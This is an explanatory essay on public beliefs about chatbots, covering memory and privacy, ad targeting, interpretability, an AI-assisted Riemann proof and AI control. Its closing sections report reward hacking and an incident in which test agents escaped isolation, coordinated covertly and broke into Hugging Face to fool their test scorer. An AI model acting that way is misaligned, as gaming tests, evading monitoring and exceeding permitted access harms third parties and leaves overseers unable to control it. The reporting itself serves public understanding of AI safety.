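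The users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the memories. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently, though probably too few to change the result much. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Even so, ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the users who had saved memories. About half of the memories (52%) described someone's thoughts or feelings, such as a fear of failure in career decisions.

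These shares are rough because the researchers labeled the memories with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and its labels for personal data matched their own in only 74% of a sample of 100. They also found that 84% of the memories came directly from what users had said. The rest presumably included both reasonable inferences and mistakes.

### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what the chatbot remembers, or ask it to forget something. Deleting a fact completely takes more work, because it may be stored in several places. The table shows what would happen to the vegetarian's information under the rules on OpenAI's help page.

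| What he does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the March chat | The chat leaves his history | Any separate saved memory about his diet |
| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it in new chats | The March chat, and possibly a log of the memory for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to his diet less often | The chat or file the information came from |
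| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops personalising its answers from memory | His past chats, which can produce new memories if he turns it on again |

To get rid of the information, he has to delete the memory and the chat, along with any other source, such as a meal plan in his ChatGPT Library. If an email in a connected account also contains it, he has to delete the email or disconnect the account.

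OpenAI calls the summary a "high-level view" that can leave out details. One of the Chinese interviewees complained that ChatGPT showed what it had remembered but not which memories it was using. ChatGPT now sometimes lists sources below a reply, and the user can open a past chat or correct a memory from that list. This is an improvement, though OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor behind the reply.

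The participant who doubted that deletion works was partly right, since OpenAI can keep logs of deleted memories for 30 days. Users cannot verify that the company deletes the logs after that.

### Facts that nobody stated

Deleting a fact also does little good if a model can infer it from other things the user has said. Several remarks together can be quite strong evidence, even though each may be weak on its own.

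Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users are taxi drivers. Of the drivers, 20% mention driving people around, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, the numbers would be:

taxi drivers who mention it = 1,000 × 20% = 200

other users who mention it = 99,000 × 0.2% = 198

probability that someone who mentions it is a taxi driver = 200 ÷ (200 + 198) ≈ 50%

A single remark has raised the probability from 1% to about 50%. If the same person also complains about airport queues, and this is five times as common among taxi drivers as among other people, the probability rises to about 83%, provided the two clues are independent.

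The figures are invented, and a language model doesn't normally do a calculation like this. But in learning to predict text, it picks up which remarks tend to go with which jobs, places and ages. Memory can strengthen its inferences by putting clues from different months into the same context.

*Beyond PII* tested whether people notice such clues. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) In June and July 2025, the researchers recruited 240 US adults through an online research platform and gave each of them four short artificial comments from a set of 32. A language model could infer one fact about the writer from each comment. In one, the writer says that after turning 30 they got more respect for driving people around, and the fact to infer is that the writer drives a taxi.

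For each comment, participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight kinds of facts: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, income, occupation and relationship status. The researchers then revealed the correct answer, asked participants how concerned they would be about including the comment in a chat, and had them rewrite the comment to hide the fact.

Participants rated the correct fact "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from picking one of the five ratings at random. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), and those who used chatbots more often did no better.

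Even this score may overstate their ability, because someone who answered "likely" to everything would have scored 100%. A second score gave equal weight to spotting the correct fact and ruling out the other seven. The average was 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.40 for random ratings, but a participant could have got 0.50 by answering "likely" every time or "unlikely" every time. Participants were therefore only slightly able to tell what a model could infer.

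Participants' rewrites prevented the inference in only 28% of cases. One comment said that an MBA had been good for the writer's career and personal life. A participant who changed "MBA" to "my degree" hid the qualification, while another removed the reference to a career but left "MBA" in. Making details vaguer worked better than paraphrasing, which was the most common strategy and the least effective because it often kept the clue in different words.

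ChatGPT succeeded in 50% of cases when the researchers gave it the same task. In one failed case, it replaced the name of a palace in Munich with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch who haunts its ornate halls, and a model could still identify the city. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove names and other explicit personal details, succeeded in at most 24% of cases. Many people leave out their name and ID number before they paste something into a chatbot, but the remaining text may still reveal where they live or what they do.

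Dash and colleagues had more success with models they trained to reword users' questions. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer linked the user to the sensitive information. Their test was different, so the figure isn't comparable with the 50%, but it suggests that software could help people remove such links, which they find hard to do themselves.

The participants in *Beyond PII* had no personal stake in the artificial comments, and they knew that each one concealed something. In their own chats, they might care more about what was concealed but be less likely to notice it. Once they knew what the artificial comments concealed, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four comments they saw, and 28% weren't concerned about any of them.

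Companies already make such inferences. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company predicts whether a user is under 18 to avoid showing ads to minors. The signals it uses include the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss.

### Ads and data from other products

The popular idea of a chatbot as a machine that collects data describes the company's records about a user much better than it describes the model. It is most accurate when the company also uses those records to choose ads, or adds information about what the user does elsewhere.

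OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would match ads to the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. If the vegetarian has a free account with personalised ads and memory on, his remark from March could affect which meal-kit ad he sees.

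By August, the ads had expanded from the original test to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In October OpenAI began rolling them out in 26 more markets, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system by then, according to Giret (2026) in *ChatGPT Ads Are Coming to 26 New Markets*. OpenAI says on its help page that personalised ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

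OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of clicks, but no access to chats or memories. The company says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. Users can stop it from using past chats and memory to choose ads, but they will still see ads based on the current conversation. To avoid ads, they can pay for a Plus or Pro plan or accept tighter limits on the free plan. Temporary chats also have no ads.

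Users who think OpenAI sells transcripts to advertisers are wrong, at least according to the company's rules. But advertisers can give OpenAI information about users. Cox (2026) reported in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers can target people by uploading a list of email addresses, phone numbers or phone advertising identifiers, which OpenAI checks for matches with ChatGPT users.

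Cox calls this "pretty normal in the advertising world" in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026), but doubts that most users realise it could be why they see an ad. OpenAI told Cox that advertisers need at least 25,000 matched users to target a list and can't see who matched, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). OpenAI also said it usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours. Those rules make it hard to single out one person. Still, OpenAI's help page is incomplete when it says ads use "information that stays within ChatGPT", because a shop's customer list comes from outside.

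OpenAI may also learn what people do on advertisers' websites. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, the security researcher Buchodi (2026) tested the tracking code that OpenAI provides to advertisers, which is similar to code from Meta and Google. On his phone, the code sent OpenAI an identifier tied to his ChatGPT account, along with data about the page he was visiting. This is one person's test, and the result may depend on the user's privacy choices. If the result holds more widely, OpenAI could connect a visit to a shoe shop's website with the account of someone who never mentioned shoes to ChatGPT.

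Meta reserves broader rights. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company can use conversations with Meta AI, including some through its smart glasses, to personalise ads and other content across its services. A chat about hiking could affect what someone sees on Instagram. Meta says it doesn't personalise ads using conversations about certain sensitive topics, including health, religion and politics.

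Google also has a lot of other information about people, because many use its search engine, email and maps. Gemini can connect to some of these services, for example to find a booking in Gmail. Permission to do this doesn't have to include permission to use the email to choose ads. ChatGPT can also use content from Gmail if the user connects the account, so a company doesn't need to own a service for its chatbot to use it.

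### A record of what people do on their computers

OpenAI went further in August 2026 with Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac. It records clicks, typing, switches between apps and other activity in the apps and websites that the user selects, and turns this activity into memories. A user could ask ChatGPT to continue with a report she was editing the day before, even if she had never told ChatGPT about it.

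This is close to the popular idea of a machine that collects everything, but users have to turn it on, and it doesn't record the screen, sound or private browsing. They can pause it or delete anything from the last ten minutes to the whole history. 9to5Mac reported that it replaced Chronicle, an experiment that relied on screenshots. At launch OpenAI offered it to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, but not in the EEA or the United Kingdom.

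The user's Mac keeps the record of clicks and typing for up to 48 hours, but OpenAI processes it on its own servers to create the memories, as IT Brief New Zealand explains. The finished memories are text files that stay on the Mac until the user deletes them.

In *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, Constantin (2026) points out that these files aren't encrypted. The user can open them and check what ChatGPT has noted about her work, but so can any other person or program with access to her files.

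## Whether AI exceeds human understanding

Users of Computer History can open and read its memory files, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. This is one reason people say AI is beyond human understanding. Some mean that users can't see how a chatbot works, while others mean that even its developers can't fully explain it. Still others mean that AI knows more than people do, or can do more. These are separate claims, so someone can be right about the developers and wrong about how much a chatbot knows.

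### Who sees AI as magic

Users can't see much of what a chatbot does, because the screen shows only part of the context and none of the calculations. They can still learn how the process works in general, just as they can learn how a car engine works without taking one apart. The 28% of US adults who chose word prediction in the Searchlight poll knew the main point of how it works.

Others think of AI as a kind of magic. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave 1,006 US adults a 25-question test about AI, then asked how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". On a seven-point scale of how magical AI seemed, people scored about 0.9 points lower, on average, for every 10 additional questions they got right.

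The strength of this link is easier to judge as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

correlation = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom) = −11.30 ÷ √(127.69 + 1,004) ≈ −0.34

Here *t* is the 0.09-point effect (before rounding) divided by its standard error, with a minus sign because the link is negative. The degrees of freedom are the number of people minus two. Squaring −0.34 gives about 0.11, so test scores account for about 11% of the variation in how magical people found AI. The figure was only about 4% in another of their surveys, of 1,000 people from an online research platform, and plenty of well-informed people find AI magical too.

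Tully and colleagues mainly studied who wants to use AI. They found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, as the table shows. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI. The correlations come from applying the formula above to the paper's results.

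| Sample | Measure of willingness to use AI | Correlation with AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Public attitudes to AI products | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
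| 1,000 online participants | Attitudes to AI products | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The figure for countries compares national averages, so it is weak evidence about individuals. It also relies on an index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity instead of a test. The link weakened when the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy.

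In a seventh study, with 1,006 participants, people who knew less about AI preferred it more for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while people who knew more preferred it more for tasks that seem to need only qualities that people and machines share, such as the ability to calculate. This fits the researchers' explanation that people who don't know how AI does something human-like find it magical, feel awe and want to use it. But the researchers didn't change anyone's knowledge or sense of magic, so the explanation remains unproven.

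People can also find AI magical without thinking that it can do anything. In the survey of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI rated it as slightly less capable at seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane, and were slightly more afraid of its effects on humanity. In calling AI magical, many of them may have meant only that they couldn't imagine how it works.

The results are less clear for chatbots. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study of 401 online workers, which had averaged the use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT with that of image generators, health apps and other tools. The estimated share of people who hadn't used writing assistants was 27% among those two standard deviations below the average in AI knowledge and 35% among those two standard deviations above it. For the other tools, the estimated share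 rose from 50% to 82%. The difference for writing assistants was statistically significant with the original study's controls but not with Inouzhe Valdes's own.

Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could advertise the magic of AI to people who know little about it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, acknowledges that such advertising may lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

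### What developers can and can't explain

Developers can see far more than users can, because they have the weights and can record every calculation behind an answer. Even so, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

His point depends on a difference between a trained model and ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for tips. If the tip comes out wrong, someone can find the faulty line and correct it. The developers of a language model also write code, but that code sets up the model's structure and runs the training, which determines the weights. Nobody writes a line that makes the model name Canberra as Australia's capital, so if it answers "Sydney", there is no such line to correct.

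Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah, who likes to say that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose how to train a system, but they don't choose every detail of the result.

Developers do understand part of how their models work. They could write out every multiplication behind the word "Canberra", but they usually couldn't say what those multiplications represent or why they produce that word. OpenAI's public account of ChatGPT's development is consistent with this, because it explains how training works but not why the model gives a particular answer. Amodei compares models to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which seems too strong, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved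 pain.

Amodei has some incentive to stress the problem. He uses it to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and he hopes that better explanations will give Anthropic a commercial advantage. But it is bad advertising for a company to admit that it can't explain its own product.

Lay users who say that nobody understands AI may be repeating what they have read. For an experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) chose published articles that seemed neutral about AI. One of these articles included the claim that "nobody fully understands" the technology behind chatbots.

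### How researchers traced one answer

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It can start with the model's neurons, small units that each combine many numbers into one. Amodei writes that researchers found a few neurons in language models that clearly stood for one word or idea, but most responded to a mix of unrelated ones. This happens because a model can represent more ideas than it has neurons by spreading each idea over many of them.

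Researchers made progress with a technique called a sparse autoencoder, which looks for combinations of neurons, called features, that stand for a single idea. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more ideas, in which case Anthropic had found at most 3% of them.

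The next step was to trace how features affect one another. Amodei gives the example of a model that answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?":

1. The word "Dallas" activates a feature for the city.
2. A group of connected features that represents being located within something activates the feature for Texas.
3. "Texas" and "capital" together activate the feature for Austin.
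4. "Austin" then gets a high score as the next word, and the software adds it to the reply.

The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the question and doesn't need to appear in the answer. It is an intermediate step inside the model, which is good evidence that the model doesn't simply find a stored answer to the whole question.

Researchers can also test an explanation like this by changing a feature. If they replace Texas with California in the second step, the model should answer "Sacramento". When Anthropic strengthened a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

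The Dallas example explains only one short answer. At the time of the essay, Anthropic had traced a small number of such connections by hand and expected a model to contain millions. Even so, Amodei expected something like a dependable brain scan for AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and several other teams identified it, some of them using interpretability tools. Finding one planted flaw is much easier than showing that a model has none. The claim that developers can't fully explain a model was right, although they can explain how they make it and some of what happens inside it.

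### From "trained on everything" to "knows everything"

The idea that a chatbot knows everything has some basis, since large models are trained on far more text than any person could read. Developers train them on around 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 250,000 years to read that much.

In a study of 568 US undergraduates by Rismanchian and colleagues, about 28% had particularly high expectations of chatbots. These students tended to answer that a model searches its data for answers and that it works through a multiplication step by step, as a person does. They rated a chatbot "very likely" to succeed at most of the tasks in the survey. The 28% is only a rough guide to how common this combination of beliefs is, because software sorted the students into three groups by their answers, while another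 method suggested eight.

But 15 trillion tokens are still far from everything. Training data usually leaves out private letters, most medical records and anything that happened after the developer collected the data, though a web search can fill in some recent events. It also can't include what nobody has written down, such as why a particular family stopped speaking to an uncle.

Models also keep only a small part of their training text, and what they keep may be wrong. If a popular myth appears more often than its correction, a model may learn to repeat the myth.

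A model can't always use a fact it has retained. For example, one training document might mention that Dallas is in Texas and another that Austin is the capital of Texas. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to connect the two facts. A model that can't do this could answer a question about each fact correctly but fail the question that combines them.

A model can combine what it has learned to produce something that wasn't in its training data. In 2026, models produced proofs for famous problems that no mathematician had solved.

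### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI now produces many new mathematical results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

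Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, while the usual estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies a limit on this error for any number *x* above 2,657:

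largest possible error = √x × ln(x) ÷ 8π

For a million, the limit is 1,000 × 13.8 ÷ 25.1, or about 550, and the actual error is 130. A computer can check whether the error stays within the limit for many numbers, but only a proof covers all of them.

Alpöge worked with Claude for months and chose much of the direction himself, but he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The result was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Written versions were more than 250,000 pages long, so there was no ordinary paper. Reading one at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

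Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Lean makes similar checking possible for proofs. Each step has to follow by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few basic assumptions, and a small program called the kernel can check every step without any understanding of concepts such as prime numbers.

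The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their members had checked four things:

- **The statement:** The hypothesis in Lean has to mean what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already examined this version, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
- **The code:** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
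- **The match:** Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib and not something easier.
- **The steps:** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

The extra checkers were there in case the kernel had a bug that let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving what it had been asked to prove. He had seen this only when someone told the AI to try. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that another checker got through the whole proof in less than half an hour.

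Mathematicians therefore had to understand the question, but not the 17 million lines of the answer. They could be confident that the hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. None of the checks covered Claude's internal workings, so they don't show how it came up with its ideas.

A Lean check covers only the code. Torres describes work by three researchers who found that the Lean proof published with another AI result, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, did not match the accompanying written proof. Anyone who trusted the written proof because of the check was relying on an argument that the computer had never examined.

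People have begun to work out what the Riemann proof does. Within two days, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the argument to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them. A shorter Lean proof was available by 25 November. Mathematicians may still need years to understand the main ideas, but nothing so far suggests that they can't.

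AI can also check human work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove a more general form of the hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Readers using AI models reported problems with it in about eight hours, according to Torres.

AI can now do some things that the best specialists in a field have not managed, but that doesn't make it better than people at everything. Mathematics is unusual in having fixed rules for what counts as a proof, so a program can check one. No program can check in the same way whether a mole needs a biopsy or a tenant should sue, so the Riemann proof is a poor reason to trust a chatbot's advice on either.

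The main reason most lay users don't know how a chatbot produces an answer is that nobody has told them, even though developers can already explain that much.

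## Whether AI is beyond human control

Whether AI is beyond human control is a separate question from whether anyone understands it. People can control something they don't fully understand. Doctors, for example, could stop prescribing aspirin long before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Understanding doesn't guarantee control either, since a company may know exactly why its product does harm and go on selling it. People who say AI is beyond human control can also mean quite different things.

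### What people mean by control

Researchers reserve the term "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. Other problems also involve a lack of control. A user who can't check whether a company deleted her tax return has lost control of her data. A government has lost control of a company if it can't stop the company from releasing a harmful product. A developer can't reliably steer a model that still gives dangerous advice after months of training against it.

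These losses of control can occur separately. Regulators might be unable to restrain a company even if its model always followed the company's instructions. A company that obeyed every law could still train a model that behaves in ways nobody intended, though this would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe as long as the company could switch the model off.

### What the polls ask

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. In it, 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 US adults a similar question from 24 to 28 September, and 64% chose "too fast" (Labow, 2026,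 *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The polls differ more on the other answers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% of the AP-NORC sample chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow". Together with the "too fast" share, these add up to 99%, so almost no one was counted as unsure. Many unsure people probably choose "about right" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure".

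Someone can think that AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or electricity bills, so neither figure is strong evidence of what people think about control. When AP-NORC asked about control directly, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. That is hard to disagree with, whether a person fears killer robots, wants doctors to have the last word on a diagnosis, or thinks that AI is already perfectly under control.

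British polls have similar problems. *UK Compass*, a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, surveyed UK adults in December 2025, with an effective sample of 2,774. It found that 80% distrust the government's ability to "control AI", a phrase that could mean controlling the companies, their models or both. The study also offers strategic advice on how to talk to voters about AI regulation, but YouGov collected the data and the sample was weighted to match the population.

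The surveys in the table cover different kinds of control. The last row comes from a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults on 4 December 2025.

| Survey | Topic of the question | Result | What might be out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Effect of more AI on the security of personal information | 71% expect it to be less secure | Personal data |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have little or none | Companies |
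| Gottfried and colleagues | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% have little or none | Companies |
| Labow | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% say extremely or very important | Unclear |
| *UK Compass* | Trust in the UK government's ability to control AI | 80% distrust it | Companies, models or both |
| YouGov | Concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% are concerned | AI itself, or people who misuse it |

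Answers to questions about regulation also reflect what people think of the government in power. Between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys, and nothing about AI itself would explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

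Some survey questions combine two kinds of control. In YouGov's daily question of 25 September 2026, people in the UK rated their confidence in AI companies to "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". Someone who believed that companies were good at keeping criminals away from their models but bad at controlling what the models do by themselves could not answer accurately.

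The question format can also affect how common a fear appears. YouGov's 75% includes 45% who were only "somewhat" concerned about what AI could eventually do. In a Censuswide survey of 2,000 UK adults, only 19% called AI a threat to humanity, according to InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. British opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in ten months. Being somewhat concerned that AI could become a threat is a much weaker position than calling it one. YouGov's daily question of 10 September 2026 asked about a still stronger claim, that AI "ending all human life" was a realistic prospect.

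### The reasons people give

Ortutay and Sanders interviewed three Americans, who each described a different problem with control over AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the film *The Terminator* and said of AI, "It's going to evolve." Kelly Opp, from New Mexico, thought that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own". Unlike the other two, she wasn't bothered by the speed.

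In the five focus groups for *UK Compass*, people talked mainly about money and power. Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, expected companies to make ordinary people dependent on AI and then cut corners to save on salaries. Rory, who works in the National Health Service, said the Labour government's position on AI was "written by the tech industry". *UK Compass* reports that every group kept returning, unprompted, to who benefits. The participants didn't doubt that somebody controls AI, but they thought the wrong people did.

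In another project, an AI interviewer from YouGov asked more than 1,200 UK adults what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Trust, control and misuse were prominent worries. The participants had all agreed to chat with an AI, so the project probably missed many of the people who trust AI least.

Theusch and Opp both describe AI as something that develops by itself. This view may come from the idea that a system fed ever more data must eventually outgrow its makers. That idea would connect the belief that chatbots collect everything with the belief that nobody can control them. The connection is plausible, but researchers have hardly studied it. The main polls cover how fast people think AI is moving and whom they trust to restrain it, but not what they think makes it advance.

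Polls could even suggest to people that a chatbot becomes more capable every time anyone uses it. Before its questions about AI in June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) told respondents in Great Britain that AI "can learn how to perform tasks by processing large amounts of data". That is a fair short definition, but someone who already thinks that a chatbot learns from every conversation could easily interpret it this way.

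The idea that AI is beyond human control is partly right. Training on more data has generally made models more capable, and training can produce behaviour that nobody chose. But the company that develops a model decides when to train it, what data to use and whether to release it. A more capable model also doesn't gain access to a bank account or a power station unless somebody connects it.

### Chatbots and agents

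Whether a model is connected to anything is the main difference between a chatbot that answers a question and an agent, a system in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task. Suppose that someone asks an agent to book a table for two near his office:

1. The model writes a request to search a booking website.
2. The software around the model sends the request and adds the result to the context.
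3. The model writes the next request, such as one to reserve a table at seven.
4. The process continues until the model writes that the task is finished.

An AI agent's model only produces text, as it does in a chat. But the agent's software carries out some of that text as instructions, so a mistake can cause an unwanted booking before anyone has read the text. An agent can also save notes and build on them later.

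Long tasks also give small failures more chances to occur. If an agent does what its user wants 99% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability that it gets through a task without going wrong is:

10 steps: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

100 steps: 0.99^100 ≈ 37%

Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this simple calculation may be too pessimistic. It still explains why a model that seems reliable in a short chat can be much less reliable when it works alone for hours.

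People have reason to fear different things from a chatbot without tools and from an agent. The chatbot can give dangerous advice, spread falsehoods or help a criminal write a convincing scam, but a person has to act on its answer. It can't transfer money or break into another company's computers. An agent can do such things if its tools and permissions allow it, or if it gets around its restrictions. Many products now offer both, so the same app may work as a chatbot for one task and an agent for another.

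The public seems to distinguish between AI that provides information and AI that acts. In YouGov's December polls, 42% of UK adults distrusted AI to provide information or recommendations, and 60% distrusted it to make decisions or take actions. A separate sample of 1,187 adults answered the questions about actions, and 72% of them said they would never trust AI to act for them without prior approval for each step.

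Ten months later, the Censuswide survey found somewhat more flexible attitudes. Only 34% of people would give an agent no control. Another 27% preferred an agent that prepares an action and waits for approval, and 23% would let it do routine tasks but ask before anything more important. InternetUA's headline figure of 84% who wouldn't give agents significant control combines all three groups, which hides that half of all respondents would accept an agent under supervision.

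People answering a poll about "AI" may not be thinking of agents. When Pew Research Center asked people for the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, for *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), the most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone who pictures a chatbot that writes emails may take a question about threats to humanity less seriously than someone who pictures the Terminator.

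### How developers keep control

Developers write rules for how a model should behave, then train the model to follow them. The training makes unwanted replies less likely but not impossible, which is why researchers could extract Harry Potter text from models trained to refuse such requests.

Training can also reward the wrong thing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, explains "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer never intended, much like a student who steals the answers to an exam. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has seen, but that some still occur.

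Before release, developers test for dangerous behaviour. A clean test result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. Suppose that a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a single failure. To find the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result, one can look for the rate that would produce it only 5% of the time:

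(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

At that rate, a model that handles a million requests a day would fail on about 1,000 of them. This estimate also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which developers can't guarantee because people use the product in unexpected ways.

After release, companies monitor how people use a model and can block accounts. They also monitor which tools an agent uses and the reasoning it writes before it acts. They can limit an agent's permissions, isolate it from the internet, or offer a powerful model only to selected customers.

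As a last resort, a company can withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, as the company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that lets people download a model's weights can't take the copies back.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

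Several of these controls failed at once in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that OpenAI was testing used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how to fool the software scoring their test.

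OpenAI didn't realise for about a week that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. The agents had escaped from an environment that should have kept them off the internet, and they lacked the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public products.

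Training didn't stop the agents from cheating, isolation didn't contain them, and nobody noticed in time. Testing is supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour before it can do damage, but this test caused the damage. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and isolation. It also asked METR and Redwood for the outside analysis, though only of events between 7 and 13 July.

The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer couldn't reliably steer its models. It was also a temporary loss of control, because nobody could restrain the agents until someone knew they had escaped, but OpenAI was able to trace what had happened and change its systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the events "exactly what has been predicted". Safety researchers had indeed long warned that AI systems might pursue a goal by means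 their developers never intended and hide what they were doing. Unlike the machines in *The Terminator*, however, these agents were only pursuing a better test score.

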